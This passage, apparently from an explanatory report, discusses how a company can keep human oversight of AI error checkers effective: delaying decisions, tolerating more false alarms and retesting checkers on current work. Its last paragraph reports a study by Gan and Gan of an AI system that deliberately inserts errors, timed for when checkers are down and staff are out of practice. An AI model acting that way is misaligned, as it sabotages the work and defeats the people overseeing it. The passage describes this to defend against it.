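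Delaying the decision requires no extra skill. The robot company can usually hold back a hazard list for a month while it repairs the checker or finds a specialist. This works only if waiting does little harm and the checker or specialist is available before the company has to decide. A doctor performing a colonoscopy, for example, cannot wait that long. Managers may also find a delay harder to accept close to a launch date, so the company should decide in advance who has the authority to stop work.

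Approvers can also catch more errors by accepting more false alarms. If they reject 20 per cent of correct entries instead of 5 per cent, the catch rate of the simulated company with the strongest checker rises from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent without any new training. But for every 1,000 correct entries, someone has to deal with 200 false alarms instead of 50, so the company needs people with enough time and knowledge to sort them out. Approvers also need some ability to tell wrong entries from correct ones, so accepting more false alarms would not help with errors they know nothing about.

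Delay and extra caution work only if someone knows that the AI has failed. People will notice if a checker crashes, but if it keeps producing confident reports about a kind of home it was never tested on, its failure is as easy to miss as the AI's failure in the heart-sound trial. The checker should therefore be tested regularly on new cases from the company's current work, as the company's engineers are.

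Gan and Gan also consider an AI system that introduces errors deliberately. Such a system could wait until the checker was down and people were out of practice. In their simulation, the company with the strongest checker misses 78.5 per cent of errors at such times. Planning for the average would therefore not protect the company. Keeping people's skill above a minimum level at all times offers more protection, although the system could still choose a kind of error that nobody had practised finding.
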